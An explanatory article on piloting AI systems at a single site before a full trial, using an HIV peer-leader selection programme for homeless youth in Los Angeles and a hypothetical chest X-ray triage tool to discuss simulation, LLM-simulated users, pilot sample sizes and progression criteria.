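# Piloting an AI system at a single site before a full trial

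## What a single-site pilot is, and the programme used as the main example

A single-site pilot of an AI system is a small live run in one of the settings where people will later use the system, such as a single hospital, welfare office or shelter. It often involves a few dozen people. Staff act on what the system produces, so its mistakes have consequences. The pilot aims to find problems and settle the design of a later trial, which will measure the benefit with many more people and a comparison group.

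Few AI systems reach such a trial. Researchers had evaluated three of the 1,357 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by December 2025 for clinical effectiveness, according to an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reported in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Trials are slow and expensive in any field. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, cite an average budget of just under £1.2 million for recent publicly funded British trials, and about eight years from the first preparatory work to a finished trial. Half of the British trials funded between 2004 and 2016 missed their original recruitment target. A pilot costs far less and can show beforehand that a trial would fail.

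### From stored records to a full trial

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that reads chest X-rays and moves any that seem to show lung cancer to the top of the radiologists' queue.

The cheapest test is a simulation, which needs no live site. The developers run the software on archived films with known diagnoses, or they build a computer model of the queue and count the days that a cancer patient would gain. Nobody's care changes, and the only risk is to the privacy of the records. The hospital learns how well the software would sort films, assuming that next month's patients resemble those in the archive and that the radiologists read the films in the order given.

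In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software runs on each day's films at the hospital, but nobody acts on the ranking. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of a chest X-ray system at an NHS trust. Radiologists and clinicians could not see the output; the evaluators reviewed it afterwards and used their findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. Live films reflect the hospital's real mix of patients and the quirks of its scanners, which stored training data may not capture, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out. Patients face no new clinical risk. Because staff could not see the output, the NHS design also ruled out automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, but it could not measure how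 much of that bias there would be if they could.

A feasibility study examines whether something can be done at all, and may not involve running the software. For example, an engineer at the hospital could check whether images from the oldest scanner arrive in a usable format, or a researcher could interview the radiologists about whether they would accept a queue reordered by software. Such a study takes staff time and requires some care with confidentiality. It can stop a bad plan early, but it cannot show that the parts work together, because it may test only one of them.

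In the pilot, the radiologists at this one hospital read films in the software's order for, say, six weeks. Patients can now be harmed, because a cancer that the software ranks low may wait longer than it would have in the ordinary queue. In return, the hospital learns whether the radiologists keep to the order, whether they override it on busy days, whether patients whom the clinic calls back actually come, and how many of those patients researchers can still trace some months later. The pilot is too small to show whether the software saves lives. If one film in a hundred shows a cancer, 600 films would include about six cancers, and with so few, chance alone could make the software look excellent or useless.

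A full trial would include several hospitals and enough cancers to estimate the difference in time to diagnosis, with a comparison group whose films are read in the usual order. It would expose more people than the other studies to any remaining faults, and if the software is good, the comparison group would go without it during the trial. It is also the only one of these studies that could show whether patients do better.

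### Loose use of the words

Authors do not use these terms consistently. Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, found that "pilot study" was used for both preparatory work before a larger trial and a small, often opportunistic trial of whether a treatment works. Official British guidance was also inconsistent. The National Institute for Health Research distinguished pilot studies from feasibility studies and treated a pilot as a smaller version of the main study. The Medical Research Council advised that a pilot need not be a scale model, as long as it addressed the main uncertainties.

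Eldridge and colleagues began with mutually exclusive definitions of feasibility and pilot studies and surveyed researchers about them. Over 70 per cent of the 93 people in the first round found the definitions appropriate, but many objected in the comments, and at an open meeting 14 of the 15 people who voted preferred wordings that let the two categories overlap. The group then adopted overlapping definitions, in which a feasibility study examines whether something can be done, whether to go ahead and how, and a pilot addresses the same questions by carrying out a future study, or part of one, on a smaller scale. Pilots are therefore only one kind of feasibility study. For AI systems, it helps to use "pilot" a little more narrowly, for a live run in which somebody acts on the output, because that is when people can be hurt.

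Seven years later, Bond and colleagues described a less innocent confusion. Many published "pilots" seemed to be called that because they were weak, with too few participants, no sample-size calculation and short follow-up. They were not preparing for a larger study. A reader judging a pilot should therefore check which study it was meant to prepare for.

The newer terms for AI testing are no more consistent. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* uses "silent" evaluation for what one team calls shadow mode, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds the name "bridge-phase" evaluation. Hospitals also have no agreed sequence of tests to follow. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) compared 46 published frameworks and found that only about one in nine called for thorough validation matched to the system's intended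 use.

### The Los Angeles programme

The researchers on one project took it through most of these stages and published an account of each. They were computer scientists and social workers, most of them then at the University of Southern California, who wanted to slow the spread of HIV among homeless young people in Los Angeles. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 2 to 11 per cent of homeless youth in the United States have HIV, up to ten times the rate among young people with stable housing.

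The work took place in drop-in centres, which offer food, clothing, help from a case worker and HIV testing to young people who do not have to live there or meet many conditions. Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such centres see a wider range of youth than shelters do, including those who sleep outdoors and those who move between friends' sofas. The young people in their trial were aged 16 to 24, and about 37 per cent were spending most nights on the street or somewhere else unfit to live in. Most clients leave a centre within about six months, so researchers could return to the same centre half a year later and find a largely new group. However, they could also lose contact with participants in the middle of a study.

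The programme relied on peer leaders, members of the group whom staff train to pass health messages to the others. Homeless youth tend to distrust adults, and their friends strongly influence the risks they take, so a message about condoms or testing may work better coming from a friend than from a social worker. In the version the team used for its trial, two or three facilitators taught groups of up to five young people a half-day course on HIV, sexual health, communication and leadership. Over the next seven weeks, staff held check-ins of about half an hour, where they praised what had gone well and helped the leaders plan the coming week's conversations. Each leader received $60 for the course and $20 for each check-in.

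All this takes staff time, and drop-in centres have little of it. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (2018), write that centres can usually train only 15 to 20 per cent of their clients, and that space and personnel limit each session to four to six people. Three sessions of four would train twelve leaders, a fifth of a group of sixty. Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, in *Influence Maximization in the Field* (2017), write that the social-science literature also recommends training a share of this size. The other 80 per cent or more have to hear the message second-hand, so its spread may depend a good deal on which clients the centre trains.

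The usual rule is to train the most popular people. It goes back to the public-health researcher Jeffrey Kelly, whose teams observed a community to find its best-liked members. Researchers with a map of who knows whom can count each person's ties, a measure called degree centrality, and choose the people with the most. The rule is appealing because people with more friends can tell more people. But popular people often know one another. If the four best-connected youth at a centre are all in one circle, that circle hears the message four times and a quieter group may never hear it. Some large peer-leader programmes had failed, and other researchers had already suggested that a poor choice of leaders was the cause.

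Computer scientists study this choice as influence maximization, the problem of picking a few people in a network so that a message starting with them reaches as many others as possible. The Los Angeles team built three systems for it. Each takes a map of friendships and recommends whom to invite.

- HEALER works out a fresh choice before each training session, using a single assumed propagation probability, the chance that an informed person passes the message to a given contact.
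- DOSIM searches for a choice that would do well across a whole range of propagation probabilities.
- CHANGE needs friendship data from under a fifth of the youth instead of all of them, and runs on a laptop.

It was unclear whether any of this would beat a simpler method. In their trial report, Wilder and colleagues call the earlier evidence on selection rules mixed. They cite one large experiment in which choosing people whom others had nominated did little or no better than choosing at random. They also cite a theoretical result that, in some networks, recruiting slightly more people at random can be preferable to mapping the network carefully. A centre with spare training places and no surveyors might reasonably recruit more people at random. The Los Angeles centres had few places, which is partly why it seemed worth optimising the choice of whom to train.

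| Study | Dates | Youth enrolled | How the team chose peer leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | From spring 2016 | 62 | HEALER |
| Pilot | Same seven-month period | 56 | DOSIM |
| Pilot | Six months after the HEALER pilot | 55 | Popularity |
| Feasibility study of data collection | Reported 2018 | 72 | No leaders chosen |
| Pilot | Reported 2018 | 64 | CHANGE |
| Full trial | September 2016 to October 2018 | 713 | CHANGE, popularity, or no leaders |

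Yadav and colleagues ran the first three pilots at two service providers, with a different group of youth in each. *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports on the HEALER and popularity pilots together, which had 11 leaders each. The next two studies each took place at a single drop-in centre, and the trial took place at three. The 2018 paper on CHANGE also uses "pilot" loosely, applying it to both of its studies although the one with 72 youth tested only the collection of friendship data and trained nobody.

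The pilots and the trial also did not follow a clear sequence. The trial enrolled its first group in September 2016, at roughly the time of the popularity pilot and well before the team had published anything on CHANGE. Two of the trial's nine groups, one of 64 youth under CHANGE and one of 54 under the popularity rule, are very close in size to two of the pilots, and the group of 54 answered an earlier version of the survey. Rice and colleagues do not explain the resemblance, which may be a coincidence. If the trial did include pilot data, those pilots were what Bond and colleagues call internal pilots, whose participants count in the final analysis, and the trial is a less independent check on the pilots than it appears.

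In the trial report, Wilder and colleagues credit the pilots with exposing problems that the project had to solve to succeed. Facebook proved useless as a source of friendship data, and many of the chosen leaders did not come to the training. They write that such problems would have been very hard to identify "without piloting algorithms in the actual environment where they will be used". But they had run pilots and valued them, and there was no comparable team that had skipped piloting to compare with. Their claim is also broader than the examples support. A few interviews might have revealed that many clients were not on Facebook, although the scramble to replace an absent leader on the morning of a training session is harder to foresee. The claim needs to be checked separately for each problem, by asking whether stored records, a silent trial or a modest feasibility study would have revealed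 it sooner.

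## What simulation can settle and what it takes for granted

Before training any peer leaders, the Los Angeles team ran simulations to compare ways of choosing them, using maps of real friendships among homeless youth. Some of the results were a reliable guide to the work at the drop-in centres. But some problems never came up in the simulations because the model didn't include them. Planners can review a simulation's assumptions before a pilot and turn many of them into questions to investigate during it.

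### How the model spreads a message

The usual model is the independent cascade. Peer leaders know the message at the start, and each has one chance to pass it to each friend, succeeding with probability p, the propagation probability. Anyone who hears it gets the same single chance with each of their own friends at the next step, and the process stops when a step reaches nobody new. Each attempt is independent of the others.

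S is the set of people the centre trains, and k is the most it can train. The objective, f(S), is the number of people who know the message at the end, averaged over all the ways the coins could fall. The aim is to find the S, with at most k members, that makes f(S) as large as possible. Checking every S is impractical, since there are more than a trillion ways to pick twelve people out of sixty. But extra leaders bring diminishing returns because their audiences overlap, and for objectives of this kind it works well to add whichever person raises f(S) most, then repeat until k people are chosen. Wilder and colleagues note in their trial report that this method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible spread.

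In a map of nine people, the best person to train can depend on p. Ana has three friends, who do not know one another. The other five people, Dee, Eli, Cal, Fay and Gus, form a chain in that order, and each knows only the people next to them. The centre can train one person. If it trains Ana, each of her friends hears with probability p, so the expected total, counting Ana, is 1 + 3p. If it trains Cal, Eli and Fay each hear with probability p. Dee and Gus each hear with probability p², because two attempts in a row must succeed, so the expected total is 1 + 2p + 2p². For any p, training one of the other seven people never gives a higher expected total than the better of these two choices.

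| p | Total if the centre trains Ana | Total if it trains Cal | Ana, as a share of the best | Cal, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 100% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 87.6% | 100% |

Ana is the better choice if people seldom pass the message on, and Cal if they usually do.

### Choosing leaders without knowing p

Nobody knew p for homeless youth in Los Angeles, and there was no data to estimate it from. Methods that learn p typically need hundreds of cascades on the same network. That is feasible on a social media platform, but one round of peer-leader training takes months.

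The team therefore looked for a choice that would do reasonably well whatever the value of p. Let f(S, p) be the expected spread from S at p, and OPT(p) the best expected spread that any permitted set could achieve at that p. The ratio f(S, p)/OPT(p) is the share of the best possible spread that S achieves. The robust objective is to choose the S whose lowest ratio, across all the values of p considered, is as high as possible. In the trial, those values covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

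With the three values in the table, Ana's lowest ratio is 87.6 per cent and Cal's is 92.5 per cent, so Cal is the robust choice. If the centre compared plain totals instead of dividing by OPT(p), the worst case would always be the lowest p, when hardly anyone passes anything on, and the centre would pick Ana based on that case alone.

CHANGE originally handled this with a short search, which Wilder and colleagues describe in their 2018 paper. It planned with each of ten values of p, scored each plan under all ten values, and kept the value whose plan had the best worst-case ratio. This takes a hundred runs of the planner, or some minutes on a laptop. DOSIM needed hours or days on a computing cluster for the same job. For the trial, the team replaced the search with a method that optimises over random mixtures of leader sets, then draws several sets and keeps the best.

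### How much the value of p mattered

The 2018 paper tested the search on friendship maps from two drop-in centres, with about 150 young people on each. For each planning value, the table gives the lowest share of the achievable spread across true values of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| p used for planning | Lowest share, network A | Lowest share, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | 92.9% |
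| 0.5 | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.9% | 89.1% |

Planning with p = 0.2 was best on both maps, but even the worst guess at p achieved about four-fifths of the best possible result. This is because every plan kept several leaders in the well-connected core of the network, where most of the reachable people were. At a low p, the planner put the leaders close together in the core. As p rose, it moved some of them to the edges, because a few leaders were then enough to cover the core.

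The team learned from the simulation that it did not need to use a pilot to measure p precisely to decide whom to invite. It still did not know how many people would hear the message, which depends heavily on p. In the nine-person example, training Cal reaches about one and a half people at p = 0.2 and nearly four at p = 0.8.

Giving every friendship the same p is also less crude than it looks, because the expected spread is the same if each friendship has its own probability, drawn independently from one distribution with mean p. This holds only if each friendship gets a single attempt or a new draw for each attempt, and the Los Angeles models allowed repeated attempts. It also fails if talkative people tend to have more friends, which seems quite likely.

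### Simulated and observed spread in the 2016 pilots

For the HEALER pilot, the team needed a single value for p, the probability that one person passes the message to another. Service providers guessed about 0.5. Yadav and colleagues simulated values from 0.4 to 0.8, found that the message's spread varied by only about 11.6 per cent, and chose the midpoint, 0.6. This is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because in their version of the cascade someone who fails to pass on the message tries again in the next round, which gives a 94 per cent chance of success over three attempts.

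After the pilots, the researchers ran the model again, starting from the leaders staff had actually trained, and compared the results with young people's answers to the follow-up survey. For HEALER and the popularity rule, simulated and observed spread differed by about 10 per cent. For DOSIM, about 40 per cent of non-leaders heard the message in the simulation, but about 70 per cent said in the survey that they had.

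Yadav and colleagues are generous in taking the two close matches as evidence that the choice of leaders, and not some outside factor, produced the results. Each observed figure rests on a few dozen survey answers, so a 10 per cent difference is about four people, and chance could easily have produced or hidden it. The comparison also covers only the total, which a model can get right while being wrong about who told whom.

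The DOSIM result is more informative. A gap of 30 percentage points is roughly ten people, which is hard to attribute to chance. A wrong value of p does not look like the cause either, because varying p from 0.4 to 0.8 on HEALER's network, which had the same diameter and a broadly similar density, changed the spread by far less. Something was probably happening at the centre that the model did not contain, such as conversations between people whom the map did not show as friends. Yadav and colleagues also suspect outside factors but do not identify them. The result was better than predicted this time, but the model could have been just as wrong in the other direction.

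Simulation let the team compare all three methods on the same network. Staff could not do this in the field, because after the first round of training leaders, many people would already have heard the message. Yadav and colleagues simulated the methods on the popularity pilot's network, and HEALER and DOSIM reached about 53 and 76 per cent more people than the popularity rule. If the cascade model is roughly right, an unlucky network does not explain the rule's poor result, but the DOSIM pilot gave substantial reason to doubt the model.

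### Turning assumptions into questions

Some of the things a planner does not know are parameters in the model, such as the propagation probability. A researcher can run the simulation with many values for these parameters and see whether the decision changes. Rerunning the simulation cannot reveal unknowns that the model leaves out.

Suppose the nine-person map omits a friendship between Ana and Dee, who is at one end of the chain. With that friendship added, Ana becomes the best choice at all three values of p. When p is 0.8, she reaches 6.1 people on average, compared with 5.6 for Cal. A planner with the incomplete map could try every p between 0 and 1 and still pick Cal as the robust choice.

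Real networks may be less fragile than this one. In their feasibility study, Wilder and colleagues counted 51 friendships from young people's own reports and 112 after adding those noticed by researchers and centre staff. They chose leaders using the self-reports alone, then simulated the spread on the fuller network. The spread was at least 87 per cent of the best they could find. Simulation could show that leaving out the extra friendships did limited damage only after people at the centre had identified them.

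Something similar happened with attendance. HEALER's model assumed that every chosen leader would turn up, so during its pilot staff had to mark absent youth as unavailable and rerun the planner. After the pilots exposed this omission, the later systems included an attendance probability, which could be varied in simulation.

A planner can draw up the list of questions by following one case through the simulation and writing down every point where somebody has to supply or do something. For the Los Angeles model, the list would look like this.

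| What the model took as given | What simulation can vary once someone thinks of it | Question for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have a map of who knows whom | The number of missing friendships | Where does the map come from, and how many friendships does another source add? |
| Staff can find the people they need | The share whom they cannot find | How many can staff find in the time available? |
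| People accept the invitation | The attendance probability | How many come, and who replaces those who do not? |
| Informed people pass the message on | The propagation probability | Who heard it, from whom, and what exactly did they hear? |
| People who hear the message act on it | Nothing, as f(S) counts only who has heard | Do they get tested, or use condoms more often? |

The last row matters most to a health service. HEALER and DOSIM maximised the number of people informed, and neither modelled behaviour. Even a perfect solution to the influence maximization problem could therefore have left HIV risk unchanged. The pilots' follow-up survey had to ask about testing separately.

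A sensible next step is to vary each number on the list in the simulation and see how much the decision changes. If it hardly changes, as with p, the pilot needs only a rough check of that number. If it changes a lot, the pilot should collect enough data to narrow the range. Anything the model leaves out goes near the top of the list, because nobody knows how much it matters. In the chest X-ray example, a developer could easily simulate radiologists who ignore the software's order on one film in five, but that simulation would not reveal that the night shift uses a different worklist.

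### Patients and users played by language models

A cascade model is of little use for testing a chatbot, because the results depend on what people type and how they respond. Developers increasingly have another language model play the patient or customer, which is cheap, puts nobody at risk, and lets them run thousands of conversations overnight. This method assumes that the simulated person behaves like a real one.

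Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each group supplied 600 responses.

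Given the full scenario and no human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 and 44.2 per cent of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the member of the public, in 300 conversations. These simulated users did clearly better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and choosing the right action 57.3 per cent of the time. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that simulated scores tracked real ones point for point. The coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, depending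 on the model, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated users' choice of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, while real people's choices varied much more.

The transcripts suggest where real conversations went wrong. In 16 of the 30 the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer.

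The experiment ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now old, tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient, and used human participants who were acting out a written case. But newer work finds some of the same faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not generally imitate people more faithfully, so progress in AI will not necessarily solve the problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found simulated users easier to satisfy, and warns that tests which rely on them may make a chatbot look better than it is. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients, whose answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents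 with the same total score. A simulator of this kind will tend to leave out unusual patients, who are often the ones a safety test most needs.

There is also respectable evidence in favour of simulation. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people ranked three AI assistants in a cooking simulator, and their rankings matched the scores from simulated users. With only three assistants, though, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) further trained a simulator on real conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer exam questions. On questions it had not seen, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose by 22 to 26 percentage points. Training an assistant with a better simulator also seems to produce a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*,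 Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a role-playing model and another with a simulator tuned to real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the original, which is no real improvement, while the other won 58 per cent.

A simulator that sounds human can still mispredict how often an AI system will succeed with real users. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) used a customer-service test in which an AI agent had succeeded with 61 per cent of real users. They gave simulators detailed personas derived from real sessions. The personas cut the error in the predicted success rate from 21 percentage points to 12 with one underlying model, made hardly any difference with another, and increased the error to more than 30 points with a third. They recommend checking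 directly whether a simulator reproduces the successes and failures of real users.

A pilot is a good place for that check. A few dozen conversations are probably too few to retrain a simulator (Chang and colleagues had more than 7,000 to draw on), but they are enough to show whether real users leave out information that simulated users always give. If they do, the developers can build that habit into the simulator before using it to screen later versions of the system. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test for medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, based its simulated users on real conversations at each deployment. It reports that this method reduces but does not eliminate the failures that reach real users, and it still calls for live monitoring.

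Even a faithful simulated patient would leave out much of what happens at a clinic. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE had done well with patient actors, and its developers had refined it using AI-simulated patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested it with 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston primary-care practice, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Its diagnostic ability held up well. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, and doctors who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' own.

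This conflicts less with Bean's findings than it might seem, because AMIE led the conversation with its own questions, and Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list rather than what the person concluded, which is what Bean and colleagues scored. The problems in Boston were practical. Patients struggled with logins and screen-sharing permissions, even though the study had excluded anyone who had only a phone. Responses became so slow that the team switched to a faster model halfway through. Research staff had to email each transcript to the clinician, and in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, the clinician reported not having had a chance to read it before seeing the patient.

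## Planning the stages: site, numbers and criteria for going on

After simulations have left a list of open questions, the planner has to choose a site, decide how many people to include, and write down before the pilot starts which results would justify a larger trial. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a week can supply 600 in six weeks, while one that takes 20 a week would need about seven months.

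### A willing site or a typical one

A pilot is easiest to run where the director is keen, the records are in order and somebody has time to help. Staff at such a site will report faults and put up with repairs. A bad result there is more informative than a good one, because if radiologists who asked for the software ignore its ordering of cases, radiologists who never asked for it probably will too. A pilot at a typical site tests the system under the conditions it will eventually have to work in, such as an old scanner, an unfilled post and a sceptical consultant. But it can also collapse before anyone has learned much, for reasons that have little to do with the system, such as a manager leaving in the second week.

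The Los Angeles team had unusually good access. Wilder and colleagues write in their trial report that the social workers had regularly offered services at the drop-in centres for ten years. The team still needed each centre's agreement to hold the study there, enrol its clients and use its rooms. It regularly convened a community advisory board that included representatives of every centre, where it explained the methods, reported progress and passed on anything useful for the centres' other work. It also had to persuade young people who tend to distrust authority to name their friends and answer questions about sex.

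Another city could copy some of this by setting up an advisory board, which would take a few months, and by introducing the questions as the researchers did. Young people were much more willing to name their contacts when researchers explained that a computer program would use the answers to pick peer leaders. But a city could not reproduce ten years of service that quickly. If a health department sent strangers to do the same interviews, they might learn about fewer friendships from each young person. The Los Angeles pilots could not show how many fewer, because a trusted team was involved throughout.

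The team did notice one way its own help made the pilots unrealistic. Mapping the friendships at a centre often took the social workers a week or more, which Wilder and colleagues call unsustainable for an agency working alone, so they designed a system that needed less data. If they had ignored their own labour, they might have trialled a method that no ordinary centre could use.

For a first pilot, a willing site is usually the better choice, provided the law allows the pilot there and the site resembles the eventual ones in the respects being tested. For example, a pilot testing whether images from old scanners arrive in a usable format needs a hospital with an old scanner. An enthusiastic head of radiology would not bias that test, but would bias a test of whether radiologists read images in the order the software suggests. The planner should also list everything the pilot site receives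 that an ordinary one would not, such as extra staff, payments to participants or a developer on call, and if possible withdraw some of it for the last week or two to see what changes.

Success at the first sites is a reason to test others. A British trial comparing surgery with a non-surgical treatment for appendicitis in children followed a feasibility study at three hospitals. The trial's protocol, *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a conservative treatment pathway*, includes a further pilot stage, partly to check that recruitment is possible at other hospitals. The planners will count recruitment as on target only if, after a year, at least ten sites are open and 160 children are enrolled.

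### How many people can reveal a problem

Mellor, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 160 protocols and reports of randomised pilots and found a median target of 60 participants, with the middle half of targets between 40 and 100. Whether 60 is enough depends on what the pilot is for.

One purpose is to bring problems to light. Suppose that a share r of potential participants would run into a particular problem, such as being unable to log in. One person avoids it with probability 1 − r, and n unrelated people all avoid it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To have confidence c of seeing at least one case, the planner needs (1 − r)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

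n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − r),

rounded up to a whole person. Viechtbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies*, proposed this for finding problems that nobody has foreseen. For a problem that affects 5 per cent of people and a confidence of 95 per cent, n is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the pilot needs 59 people.

| Share of people with the problem | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 20 people show it | Chance that 60 people show it |
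|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% | over 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 95% |
| 2% | 149 | 33% | 70% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 45% |

A pilot with 60 people will almost certainly reveal any problem that affects one person in ten. More often than not, it will miss a problem that affects one in a hundred, which would affect 500 people in a service with 50,000 users.

The usual calculation uses 5 per cent for two different quantities, the problem probability (r) and the significance level, which are easy to confuse. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey in Palestine, used the formula to size the pilot of its questionnaire and described r as the "problem probability or significance level". Setting r at 5 per cent is a judgement about how common a problem must be before the planner insists on finding it. For a nuisance,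 10 per cent may be acceptable, but even 1 per cent is too high for a problem that could injure a patient, and a small pilot is the wrong way to look for one.

Planners can also use the formula in reverse when a pilot ends with no cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the upper limit on the true frequency as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. If none of 60 patients comes to harm, the upper limit on the true rate of harm is therefore 4.9 per cent, or nearly one patient in twenty.

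The formula also assumes that somebody notices every case. If staff notice only half of them, the chance of detecting a 5 per cent problem among 60 people falls from 95 to 78 per cent, the same as for a 2.5 per cent problem when every case is noticed. Having someone watch and ask questions can often improve a pilot more than enrolling another twenty people.

A more serious difficulty is that patients may be the wrong people to count. Suppose three nurses use a system with 60 patients, and one nurse in five would misread its display. The pilot has a 49 per cent chance of including a nurse who misreads it, however many patients the three nurses see. Similarly, if one hospital in five has a records system that garbles the input, a single-site pilot has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a planner would need 14 hospitals for 95 per cent confidence. The planner will learn more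 about such problems from a few telephone calls to other hospitals than from a larger pilot.

### How precisely a pilot can measure a rate

A pilot can also estimate a number that the full trial will depend on, such as the share of invited people who attend. If 30 of 60 invited people come, the estimate is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 13 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be from 37 to 63 per cent. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require inviting nearly 100 people, and reducing it to 5 points would require nearly 400.

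The rate must apply to all 60 people. In the Los Angeles pilots, about 60 young people enrolled, but the staff invited only some of them to train as peer leaders. If a centre invites 20 and ten come, the margin on the attendance rate is 22 points. In the trial, Wilder and colleagues set the attendance probability at 0.5, based on their pilots. That was a sensible working figure, but it could hardly be distinguished from 0.4 or 0.6 with pilots of this size, so it was worth simulating whether the choice of leaders changed across that range.

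Most statistical advice on pilot size concerns yet another purpose, which is to measure how much an outcome varies from person to person so that a statistician can calculate the size of the full trial. A common rule is 12 people per group. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, cite a rule that varies with the size of the effect the main trial is designed to detect. For a main trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect, it recommends 75 people per group in the pilot if the effect is very small, 25 if it is small, 15 if medium and 10 if large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* warns against using such a rule without checking that the pilot has the same purpose. Twelve people per group may give a usable estimate of variation, but a group of that size has only a 46 per cent chance of revealing a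 problem that affects one person in twenty.

If the full trial will assign whole sites to one method or another, as the Los Angeles trial did, its size also depends on how much sites differ. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015) deals with pilots for such trials. A pilot at one site cannot measure the differences between sites, so the planner has to estimate them from existing records or from a pilot at several sites.

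### Green, amber and red

Progression criteria are the thresholds that decide whether to go on, change the plan or stop. Researchers once mostly used a single cut-off. The three-colour scheme instead uses green for a result good enough to proceed, amber when the plan needs changing, and red when the larger trial may not be feasible. Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, audited 134 publicly funded British trials. Among those with criteria for a pilot phase, 2 of the 17 approved in 2015 used three colours, compared with 16 of the 26 approved in 2016.

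The middle band is useful because chance can easily sway the results of a small pilot. Suppose a hospital will go ahead only if at least 60 per cent of called-back patients attend, and the true rate is 65 per cent. With 60 patients, it would fail this test by bad luck about one time in six. Mellor and colleagues found that pilots had four criteria on average. A pilot that had to pass four independent tests, each with the same chance of failing by bad luck, would fail about half the time even if every true rate was above its threshold.

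The table below is for the chest X-ray pilot, in which radiologists read about 600 films in the software's order over six weeks. It assumes they call back about 60 patients and work about 60 reading sessions. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Measure | Green | Amber | Red | What to do if it is not green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness: films that reach the software in a usable format | 95% or more | 85–94% | Under 85% | Trace the failures to a scanner or a shift, repair, and repeat for a week |
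| Attendance: called-back patients who come for their scan | 80% or more | 60–79% | Under 60% | Ring the patients who missed it, ask why, and change the invitation or the hours |
| Use by staff: sessions in which radiologists keep to the software's order | 80% or more | 50–79% | Under 50% | Sit in on sessions and ask why they departed from it |
| Harm: cancers read later than the hospital's limit because the software ranked them low | None, and no near misses | A near miss that a daily check caught | One or more | Amber: review the case that day. Red: return to the ordinary queue and investigate |

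With these thresholds, the hospital whose true attendance is 65 per cent would correctly be rated amber about four times in five.

The row on harm has no percentages because the pilot will include only about six cancers, too few for a limit of 5 per cent to mean anything, and because a single delayed cancer is serious enough to act on straight away. Green in this row is only weak evidence that delays are rare. Even with no delays among six cancers, the backwards formula gives a true rate of delay that could still be as high as 39 per cent.

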